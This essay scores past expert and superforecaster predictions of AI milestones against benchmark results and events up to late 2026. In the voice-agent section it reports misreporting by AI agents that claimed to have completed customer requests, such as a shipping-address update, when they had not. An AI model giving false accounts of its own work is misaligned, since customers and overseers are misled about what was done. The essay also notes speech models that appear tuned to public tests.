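| Phone banking | Unresolved, with 2026 as the earliest defensible date | Tests compare machines with each other, not with a bank's operators |
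| Transcription in noise and varied accents | 2022 at the earliest, possibly not yet | Machines still fail on real-world recordings, but people mishear things too |
| Reading aloud | Unresolved | The task requires an expert listener and a voice actor |
| Bestseller | Unresolved | The task is about quality, which sales measure badly |

### Passing for a person

The survey had no task for open conversation. Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of it in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each judge chatted with both at the same time for up to five minutes. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

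Some of the language models got only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, plus some background information. Others were also told to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that judges could spot a weak machine, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human:

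| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges cannot tell a machine from a person, the machine should win about half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half the time in both groups, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

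By March 2025, a machine with the right instructions could pass for a person in a short text chat. But the judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few tried this.

Phone banking requires skills that a machine could lack even if it passed every Turing test. The survey's examples of the task were helping a customer to order a replacement card and explaining how to use part of the bank's website. An operator has to understand a spoken request, confirm who is calling, apply the bank's rules and change the right record. A bank's system could do all of this well while telling every caller that it is a machine.

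### A simulated bank

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a closer test, with 97 customer-service tasks at an invented bank. A language model plays the customer, communicating by text. The AI agent has to search 698 documents about the bank's products and rules, work out from them which software tools it needs, and leave the bank's database in exactly the right state. The average task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten actions.

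One task closely resembles the survey's example. A customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions mean the agent has to cancel it instead.

In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave models exactly the documents each task required, the best score was 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the right rules was only part of the difficulty. By the start of December the best score without that help had doubled to 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard for the same test. Two other models scored just above 50%.

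A bank also needs an agent to get the same request right every time. In the March tests, no model completed more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four attempts. If the best model had had a 25.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only 0.4% of them four times in a row (0.255⁴), so models seem to be fairly reliable on some tasks and poor on the rest. A bank could give them the tasks they do reliably and send other calls to people, but the survey's definition includes "many one-off tasks", which are the hardest to prepare a machine for.

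A score of 51% doesn't mean that machines would fail half of a real bank's customers, because Shi and colleagues steered the conversations towards awkward cases, such as a customer who finds a card in a jacket pocket after the agent has frozen it, and because one wrong database entry fails the whole task. Reviewers confirmed that every task had a solution, but this doesn't show how often a trained operator would find it.

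### Service calls by voice

A phone operator also has to hear the customer correctly. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 simulated calls to a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. A program spoke the customer's lines in a range of accents, with background noise and a poor phone connection, and sometimes interrupted the agent.

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks by text. Voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed between 31% and 51% when the caller spoke clearly in an American accent, and between 26% and 38% in the realistic conditions. In the shop calls, accents reduced the average score by 10 points, interruptions and other natural turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points but Google's by only 1.

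Many calls went wrong early because the agent misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out letter by letter, and so could not confirm who was calling. In one call, the agent claimed to have updated a shipping address when it had not. The agents also behaved in ways that would irritate callers. xAI's interrupted callers nearly once per turn, Google's failed to respond to almost a third of callers' turns, and OpenAI's responded to nearly every cough and aside.

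Voice agents then improved quickly. Sierra's article *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026. Sierra is the company behind both benchmarks, and it also sells customer-service agents. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test itself, scored the April model at 52%. But by mid-November its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed a newer model, Phonic 1, at 80%, close to what GPT-5 had scored by text.

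Real people find voice agents easier to use than these scores suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid participants talk to two unnamed agents about the same errand, such as ordering a takeaway, and choose the one they prefer. In August 2026 the best-liked agent completed only 74.6% of the errands that required it to do something, while the most successful agent completed 94.7%. Some agents sounded as though they had done what the caller asked when they hadn't. By November there was less conflict between being liked and completing errands, as Google's Gemini 3.8 Live ranked second for preference and completed 93.2% of the errands.

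OpenAI's August 2025 model completed 89.4% of the arena's errands but only about 30% of the simulated service calls. Whether machines can match a bank's operators therefore depends heavily on how many of the bank's calls are like the lost wallet rather than like ordering a takeaway.

The arena also compares agents only with one another. Testing the survey's condition about annoyance would require sending similar callers to a machine and to human operators, then asking both groups how annoying they found the call.

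### What banks have done

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs and use a voice bot on its line for incoming enquiries. The bank told the staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, that its AI agents were reducing the number of calls people had to answer, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The union disagreed, and its statement, *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones.

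In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the bank admitted its assessment had been an "error" and that it still needed the 45 roles. According to the same article, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, rehired some of its customer-service staff after replacing them with chatbots.

The union had an interest in telling the story this way, and the bank may have misjudged how many staff it needed even if its bot handled each call well. Still, the bank had good reason to defend its bot, yet conceded that it could not cut even a small part of its contact-centre workforce of 2,400.

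A year later, large banks still had people answering the phone. *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that more than 18,000 of the bank's service representatives use an AI assistant during calls. The assistant summarises why the customer is calling and suggests what to do next, which has shortened the average call by nearly a minute. Some banks may be replacing more staff. In November 2026 the heads of Australia's four biggest banks faced a parliamentary inquiry over thousands of job cuts, according to *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (The Queenslander, 2026). But those cuts include jobs moved abroad, so the total doesn't show how many operators machines replaced.

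Banks' adoption of AI is also only indirect evidence of what is feasible. A bank may keep its operators because of regulation, the consequences of mistakes or customers' preferences. The simulated bank tests general-purpose models on rules they were not trained on, so a lab that spent a year adapting a system to one bank's documents and past calls would presumably do much better.

Phone banking could therefore be dated to 2026 by a generous standard, since agents that year completed about 95% of simple errands with live callers and scores on the banking tasks doubled within nine months. Agents have not yet been shown to meet a stricter standard that requires the full range of one-off requests or evidence about annoyance. Either way, the 2016 median forecast of 2022 was at least three or four years too early. The 2022 panel's median of 2027 could still be right.

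### Transcription in noisy places

The survey's transcription milestone required a machine to transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy environment as well as a typical person. In 2015, the system in *Deep Speech 2* made almost twice as many errors as people on noisy recordings. Levermore and Alexander both judged that machines had since closed the gap, and Alexander dated this to 2022, when OpenAI released its transcription model Whisper.

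Later work gives some reason to doubt that verdict. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found that real-world accents, noise, emotion and conversation caused failures that the usual tests on clean speech missed. In one example from *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, Hugging Face's article about the benchmark, error rates were about four times as high for speech over noise as for speech over music.

The article also describes signs that developers may have tuned some models to well-known public tests. Several models reproduced known mistakes in the official transcripts. Some filled in words that the testers had removed from the recording, which a model could do only by guessing or by having seen the text before. Published error rates may therefore make machines look better than they are.

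Mishearing also mattered in the simulated service calls. In 26 of the 91 failed calls that Ray and colleagues examined, the first serious error was a transcription mistake by the agent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they examined only failures, the accents were synthetic, and the models had to hold a conversation at the same time.

None of these failures shows that a typical person would have done better. People also mishear names on a bad line, and "F" and "S" are easy to confuse over the phone. Settling the question would require testing machines and ordinary listeners on the same difficult recordings.

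The best single estimate of when machines reached this milestone is 2022, but it relies on two graders who had discussed their verdicts with each other, and a strict judge could still call the task unmet. If 2022 is right, the median forecast was four years too late in the 2016 survey and five years too late in the 2022 survey, while the 2016 aggregate forecast, which gave a 50% chance by 2024, was about two years too late.

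### Reading aloud to an expert

The voice-agent tests from 2026 did not ask expert listeners to tell a machine from a voice actor. Ray and colleagues' reviewers could understand the agent in all 91 calls they checked, but a clear voice can still sound artificial. Artificial Analysis had participants compare one machine with another. It noted that the agents people preferred tended to sound more natural and produce fewer odd noises, so at least some of the others still had audible flaws.

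Live agents' task is also harder than the one in the survey, because they have about a second to start replying, while a system that records a passage can take as long as it needs. A lab might therefore meet the survey's standard well before its phone agents sounded human.

Software is a poor substitute for expert listeners. In the VoiceEQ benchmark, leading speech models agreed with trained human raters most on questions with a clear answer, such as whether a word was pronounced correctly. Whether a voice sounds like a real actor is much less clear-cut.

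Listening tests often ask people to rate how natural a voice sounds, as the *WaveNet* tests did in 2016. Equal ratings would not meet the survey's condition, because a synthetic voice could score as highly as an actor on average and still have a quirk that lets listeners identify it every time. Similarly, judges in a Turing test chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but were usually wrong about which was human.

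In a direct test, an expert would listen to pairs of recordings and say which one in each pair was the actor. The test would need many pairs, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. An expert who can identify the actor 60% of the time would get 12 out of 20 pairs right on average, but someone guessing would get 12 or more about a quarter of the time. With 200 pairs, the expert would average 120, and someone guessing would do that well only about 0.3% of the time.

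Without such a test, the forecast for reading aloud has no resolution date. But if Alexander was right that machines could not do the task in June 2023, the 2016 median forecast of 2026 was at most about three years too late.

### Good enough to be a bestseller

In 2016 AI Impacts asked only for fiction "good enough" to make the *New York Times* best-seller list, while the 2019 survey and Alexander's summary of the task both require a novel that makes the list. Sales don't depend only on quality, so a machine could meet one version of the milestone without meeting the other.

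If a publisher announced that a machine had written its new thriller, and the publicity put the book on the list for a week, that would meet the 2019 version. It would be poor evidence for the 2016 version, since people buy a book before reading it, and many of these buyers would be curious about the machine. Several months on the list would be better evidence, because by then buyers would have heard from readers.

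An excellent novel written by a model could meet the 2016 wording even if it appeared under an unknown name, without advertising, and sold 300 copies, although this would be hard to prove. The inclusion of short stories also suggests that AI Impacts had quality in mind, because the list ranks books and a single story would have little chance of appearing on it.

To measure quality separately from sales, researchers could have people read machine-written fiction and recent bestsellers without knowing which is which. A convincing comparison would need whole books, which take each reader days to finish, because a page or two of each would mostly test style. A bestselling novel also has to keep its plot consistent and its readers interested for several hundred pages.

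It is also unclear how much human help the milestone allows. If a person invents the plot, chooses the best of ten drafts of every chapter and rewrites the dialogue, the book shows what the person and the machine can do together. The survey's wording was a system that can "write" the novel, which seems to allow an editor but not a co-author. Writers who rely heavily on a model also have a reason to hide it, as pupils did when they used ChatGPT for essays, so a largely machine-written book could sell well without its readers knowing.

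The bestseller milestone is therefore unresolved. A judge would have to decide what "good enough" means and how much human help to allow before giving it a date. The two ESPAI panels' median forecasts, 2046 and 2032, are both still in the future.

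## Whether forecasts made after ChatGPT were better

When AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, ChatGPT had been available for almost a year and GPT-4 for seven months. The 2,778 researchers who replied expected most milestones slightly sooner than the 2022 panel had, but they still gave future dates for several language tasks that machines had probably already done. Forecasters with good records had also underestimated language models in 2022.

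### How far the dates moved

Grace and colleagues published the 2023 survey results in a journal in October 2025. Of the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, 21 had earlier predicted dates than before and 11 had later ones. On average, the predicted date moved one year earlier. Since the surveys were 14 months apart, the average predicted wait fell by about two years.

The HLMI date moved much further, from 2060 to 2047, and the FAOL date moved from 2164 to 2116. The two dates are still 69 years apart, though the definitions describe nearly the same event. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions and got an even chance by 2073. He also found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, which makes the 2023 panel seem more confident of early human-level AI than its answers as a whole suggest.

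The 2023 panel included authors from three more conferences and a journal, but this doesn't explain the shift. On eight of the nine language tasks, people who had published at the two original conferences gave dates within about seven months of the other respondents' dates. The gap for the ninth, phone banking, was 16 months.

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that the dates had moved later for 15 of them. Later dates can be reasonable for tasks that machines still can't do, but not for tasks they have already done.

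### Forecasts for tasks already done

Grace and colleagues rank the tasks by when the aggregate forecast reaches 50%. Writing simple Python code comes first, and 80,000 Hours gives its date as 2025. Eight of the nine language tasks fall between that and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further to improve its score on a test), which the panel expected by 2028, so their dates are between about 2025 and 2028. According to a summary by AI Impacts, the expected wait for a bestseller fell by more than half, which moved its date to about 2030.

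The table lists the language tasks in the order the panel expected machines to reach them. The second column shows how much the average wait for a 50% chance fell between 2022 and 2023, among people given the fixed-probabilities framing. The third column is that drop minus the 14 months between the surveys, which is how much earlier the forecast date became.

| Task | Fall in wait (years) | Date moved earlier by (years) | Best estimate of when machines did it |
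|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 1.2 | 0 | March 2023 |
| Factoid questions | 1.6 | 0.4 | early 2023 |
| Reading aloud | 1.9 | 0.7 | unresolved |
| Transcription | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2022, disputed |
| Open-ended questions | 2.3 | 1.1 | early 2023 |
| Translation | 2.7 | 1.5 | March 2023 |
| Questions without definite answers | 5.0 | 3.8 | November 2022 |
| Phone banking | 1.2 | 0 | unresolved |
| Bestseller | 6.1 | 4.9 | unresolved |

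By these estimates, machines had done five of the nine tasks, and possibly transcription as well, before the survey began, so the correct forecast for those five was zero years. Four months earlier, Alexander had published a scorecard that counted the essay and all three question-answering tasks as done.

A strict judge could date the factoid and open-ended questions to 2025 and translation to mid-2025, which would make the panel's forecasts for them about right or somewhat late. But even the latest defensible dates for the essay (mid-2023) and for questions without definite answers (March 2023) came before the survey, so the forecasts for those two were too late even by a strict standard. The panel also expected machines to manage questions without definite answers last of the five milestones, when they probably managed them first.

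In 2022, the median waits for these five tasks were between 3 and 10 years. The 2023 respondents shortened the average wait by roughly a third to a half of those figures, when they should have shortened it to zero. This comparison is rough because it measures changes in averages against medians. The wait for HLMI fell by a similar proportion, from 37 years to 24. Respondents may have reacted to ChatGPT by shortening all their estimates without checking which tasks language models could now do.

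### Bestsellers before theorems

AI Impacts added seven tasks in 2023, most of them about programming, AI research or mathematics. The panel expected only six of the 39 tasks to take more than ten years. Grace and colleagues list the waits for an even chance:

- 12 years to replicate a published machine learning study
- 12 years to work out the equations that govern a virtual world
- 17 years to install the wiring in a new house
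- 19 years to carry out a machine learning study and write a paper about it
- 22 years to prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish
- 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input

The panel thus expected a machine to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could do either of the mathematical tasks, but one of the mathematical tasks came first. In September 2026, three years after the survey instead of the 27 the panel had forecast, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The bestseller milestone is still unresolved.

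This error is much larger than any error on the language tasks, even though the panel had already seen GPT-4. The 2023 respondents may have assumed that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. That would also explain why they expected questions without definite answers to take longer than factoid questions.

### What the organisers say about accuracy

Grace and colleagues doubt that their respondents are accurate forecasters across the survey's questions. The respondents are experts in AI but not in forecasting, and experts in other fields have often forecast poorly. The respondents also disagree so widely that only a few can be close to the truth. Differences in wording that shouldn't matter, such as asking about tasks instead of occupations, shift their answers by decades.

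Their most extreme example comes from another study, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed.

Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, and that few people are better placed than AI researchers to make an educated guess. They recommend using the survey alongside other evidence, such as trends in AI progress and professional forecasters' judgements.

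Averaging forecasts cancels out errors only if some people guess too early and others too late. Nobody could guess too early for the tasks that machines had already done, so a larger panel could not have corrected the error. The 2023 averages, with around 250 people per task, are much more precise than those from 2016, but not necessarily more accurate.

The 2024 panel may have done better, but AI Impacts had not posted its results on its blog by May 2026.

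### Superforecasters and AI experts

Good general forecasters might avoid some of these mistakes. An early test came in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest with prizes through the forecasting company Hypermind. Two of the questions were about MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best model to score 57% on MMLU and 13% on MATH by June 2022. Steinhardt reported the actual scores, 68% and 50%, in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

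A larger test, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, began that same month. Its 169 participants included experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The tournament ran from June to October (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*), so it overlapped with the 2022 ESPAI and ended a month before ChatGPT's release. Participants discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another, while most ESPAI respondents spent only minutes on the whole survey.

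By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
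| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. Treating each outcome as a yes-or-no event gives the experts a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But there are only four questions, and they aren't independent tests, because better language models influenced all of them.

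The experts may have done better on AI because experts expect faster progress in their own fields, not because they knew more about AI. The tournament also asked about green technology, and the experts in that field overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. The median expert forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

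Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

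The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The rules would be less useful for the ESPAI tasks, since school essays, for example, have no yearly score to extrapolate. For benchmarks with regular scores, a forecaster who departs from the trend should have a good reason.

### A panel that answers every month

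The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. The questions cover benchmark scores and AI's uses and effects on society. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, LEAP can show whether individuals change their minds, which the ESPAI rarely can.

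The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in mid-2025 and again in April or May 2026. They predicted AI's level in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants barely changed their forecasts, but 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

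In the same 2026 survey, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80% and, if it did happen by then, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters gave the same chance and, on the same condition, expected it in 2047.

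The experts' date of 2050 assumes that the event happens this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Their overall chance therefore reaches 50% later, when the chance under that assumption is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). They put the 75% point under the same assumption at 2065, so a straight line between the two dates reaches 62.5% in about 2057. That is ten years later than the ESPAI's 2023 date for HLMI, even though HLMI is in most respects the harder standard. By this measure, AI experts' forecasts have not become steadily earlier since ChatGPT, though the two panels contain different kinds of people.

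### LEAP's first results

Events have already overtaken, or nearly overtaken, three of the panel's forecasts:

| Question | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
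| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps to | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a score that the experts had not expected until 2030. The benchmark's problems change over time and newer sets may be harder, so the institute warns that future scores could be lower.

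The second measure comes from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. When the institute opened its survey on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours, and the public's was 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than 80% of the increase that the experts had expected over eight months.

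Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives the odds for the Millennium Prize problems. Panelists who gave high odds argued that mathematics is easy to check, and some thought Navier–Stokes might suit AI. Sceptics thought such problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that current methods couldn't produce. The panel did much better than the 2023 ESPAI respondents, who expected this to take until 2050, but it answered two years later and its question also counted substantial help from AI. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this outcome alone doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated.

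All three forecasts look too cautious, but the timing makes this likely, as it did in Alexander's scoring of the 2022 ESPAI. Before its deadline, a forecast can prove too low but not too high. LEAP will be a fairer test once many of its deadlines have passed.

Another early LEAP result is harder to interpret. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer by 2030, as the best match for events. The average answer was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the summary after a reader objected.

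A reader of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which discusses the mistake, commented that even the slowest scenario assumed a lot of progress. Panelists who expected less had no suitable option, so the choice of scenarios may have pushed the answers towards faster progress, much as the choice of years seems to have affected answers to the ESPAI.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

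The website AI Digest surveyed people's forecasts of AI's progress during 2025, so the deadlines have all passed. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

This is the best result for forecasts made since ChatGPT, but the test was easier than the ESPAI's because the questions looked only a year ahead and the benchmarks already had scores to extrapolate from. AI Digest also published its survey for people to fill in, whereas AI Impacts invited researchers by email and assigned their tasks at random. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, explains that the survey helps track a scenario in which AI automates AI research and its abilities then surge. People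 interested in that scenario probably follow benchmarks closely, so they would have been less likely than the 2023 ESPAI panel to give a future date for something machines could already do.

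## The 2016 forecasts scored after ten years

Half of the 2016 panel estimated the probability that machines would be able to do each task within ten years. That deadline passed in mid-2026, so their answers can now be scored without fitting curves. The other half gave dates by which they thought machines had an even chance of being able to do each task, and most of those dates have passed too. In 2023 Levermore expected that another five years would give "a good sense" of how the panel had done on its 50% estimates, but three years were nearly enough for the language tasks.

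In the medians that AI Impacts published, the fixed-probabilities half gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The fixed-years half did so for only 16, and the aggregate forecast, which combines both halves, did so for 20.

A task can count as feasible up to a year before a lab demonstrates it, so only verdicts of "not done" are provisional until mid-2027.

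### Language forecasts against outcomes

The table gives each group's 2016 forecast, the 2022 median and the dates from the earlier sections, with the best single estimate in brackets. Errors are in years from the best estimate. "Late" means the forecast date came after machines could do the task.

| Task | 2016 median for an even chance | 2016 chance by mid-2026 | 2022 median | When machines could do it | Error in 2016 | Error in 2022 |
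|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2023 | 50% | 2027 | late 2022 to mid-2025 (March 2023) | 0.3 late | 4.3 late |
| Factoid questions | 2021 | 50% | 2026–27 | November 2022 to 2025 (early 2023) | 1.6 early | 3.9 late |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | December 2021 to 2025 (early 2023) | 3.4 late | 4.4 late |
| Questions without definite answers | 2026 | 40% | 2032 | December 2021 to March 2023 (November 2022) | 3.6 late | 9.6 late |
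| History essay | 2023 | 25% | 2025 | November 2022 to mid-2023 (March 2023) | 0.3 late | 2.3 late |
| Transcription | 2026 | 65% | 2027 | disputed (2022) | about 4 late | about 5 late |
| Phone banking | 2022 | 40% | 2027 | unresolved, 2026 at the earliest | at least 3.5 early | not yet due |
| Reading aloud | 2026 | 50% | 2027 | unresolved | unknown | unknown |
| Bestseller | 2046 | 1% | 2032 | unresolved | not yet due | not yet due |

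For the first five tasks, the 2016 median forecasts were 1.2 years too late on average, and the 2022 medians were 4.9 years too late. But the 2016 medians come only from the fixed-probabilities group. The fixed-years group gave machines a 50% chance of doing three of the five tasks by mid-2026, answering questions without definite answers by about late 2029, and writing the essay by 2036. Those dates were about six years too late on average, a larger error than the 2022 panel's, though the 2016 respondents were forecasting much further ahead.

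Some of these errors are uncertain by several years. The 2016 median for open-ended questions could be 1 to 4.5 years late, depending on when machines first beat an expert. For factoid questions, it could be about 1.5 to 4 years early.

The five-task average also leaves out tasks that machines were slow to do. Adding transcription (forecast four years too late) and phone banking (forecast at least three and a half years too early) reduces the 2016 medians' average error to at most 0.9 years too late.

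### The score at ten years

The fixed-years answers can be given a Brier score directly. For the fixed-probabilities group, a straight line between the published medians gives an estimate of the chance at ten years. For translation, those medians were 7 years for a 50% chance and 15 years for a 90% chance. Ten years is three-eighths of the way from 7 to 15, so the estimated chance is 50 + (3/8 × 40) = 65%.

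| Task | Outcome used | Fixed-years chance | Squared error | Fixed-probabilities chance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | done | 50% | 0.25 | 65% | 0.12 |
| Factoid questions | done | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Open-ended questions | done | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Questions without definite answers | done | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.25 |
| History essay | done | 25% | 0.56 | 65% | 0.12 |
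| Transcription | done | 65% | 0.12 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Reading aloud | either | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Phone banking | not done | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Bestseller | not done | 1% | 0.00 | 10% | 0.01 |

On the first five tasks, the fixed-years group scores 0.33 and the fixed-probabilities group 0.15, where lower is better. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so the fixed-probabilities half of the panel looks skilled, while the fixed-years half looks worse than a coin toss. Disagreements about dates don't affect this result, because even the latest defensible dates for these tasks fall before mid-2026.

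The comparison favours optimists, however, because machines did all five tasks. When every outcome is a success, a higher probability always gives a better score. Someone who had given every task in the survey a 100% chance would have a perfect score of 0 on these five. Adding the other four tasks changes the picture:

| Tasks counted | Fixed-years score | Fixed-probabilities score |
|---|---|---|
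| The five tasks that machines have done | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Those five and transcription, counted as done | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| All nine, with phone banking and the bestseller not done | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| All nine, with transcription also not done | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| All nine, with only the bestseller not done | 0.27 | 0.14 |

With all nine tasks included, the gap between the groups nearly disappears. Most of the change comes from phone banking, which the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance. If someone shows by mid-2027 that a machine can do a bank operator's job, that group's score returns to 0.14. The unresolved verdict on reading aloud makes no difference, because both groups gave that task a 50% chance.

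A score of 0.23 is unimpressive. A forecaster who knew that machines would do six of the nine tasks, but not which six, and gave each a 67% chance would have scored 0.22. Averaging the two groups' probabilities also gives 0.22, slightly better than either group alone, which supports Grace and colleagues' decision to weight the two framings equally.

The scores are based on few answers. For the essay, the fixed-years figure is the median of 22 people's estimates. Their average was 36%, and using it for that task alone would improve the group's score on the first five tasks from 0.33 to 0.30.

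### Mathematics came decades early

The panel's largest known errors are in mathematics. The survey's two mathematical tasks were matching the best human entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America, and proving publishable theorems. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave machines a 5% chance of achieving each within ten years. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median year for a 50% chance was 2051 for the Putnam and 2066 for the theorems.

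AI reached roughly the Putnam standard in December 2025. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company's theorem-proving system, AxiomProver, took that year's exam. An official proctor provided each part after it began. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and solved all 12 problems, eight of them before the exam ended. The best of the 4,335 students scored 110 points out of 120 and the median student scored 2, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

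Whether this met the survey's wording depends on the time limit. Each problem is worth ten points, so eight complete solutions would earn 80 points, well below the best student's score. One of the eight took 185 minutes, slightly more than the three hours students have for each half of the exam. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved the other four problems over the following days.

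AI Impacts defined the milestone as a machine that performs "as well as the best human entrants" and didn't mention a time limit. A lenient judge would therefore date the milestone to December 2025, while a strict one would require 110 points within six hours. By the lenient date, the forecast was about 25 years too late. Under the strict standard, the error would fall below ten years only if machines didn't meet it until the 2040s. Even the panel's date for a 10% chance, 2031, was later than the lenient date.

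The theorem task is harder to resolve. A machine has to prove theorems worthy of a top journal "routinely and autonomously", and come up with the theorems itself. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was far harder than the task required, and AI has solved other famous problems since, so the "routinely" requirement is no longer much in doubt. But people had posed these problems. A judge could therefore call the task unmet, or could give more weight to the proofs and date it to autumn 2026, 40 years before the median forecast.

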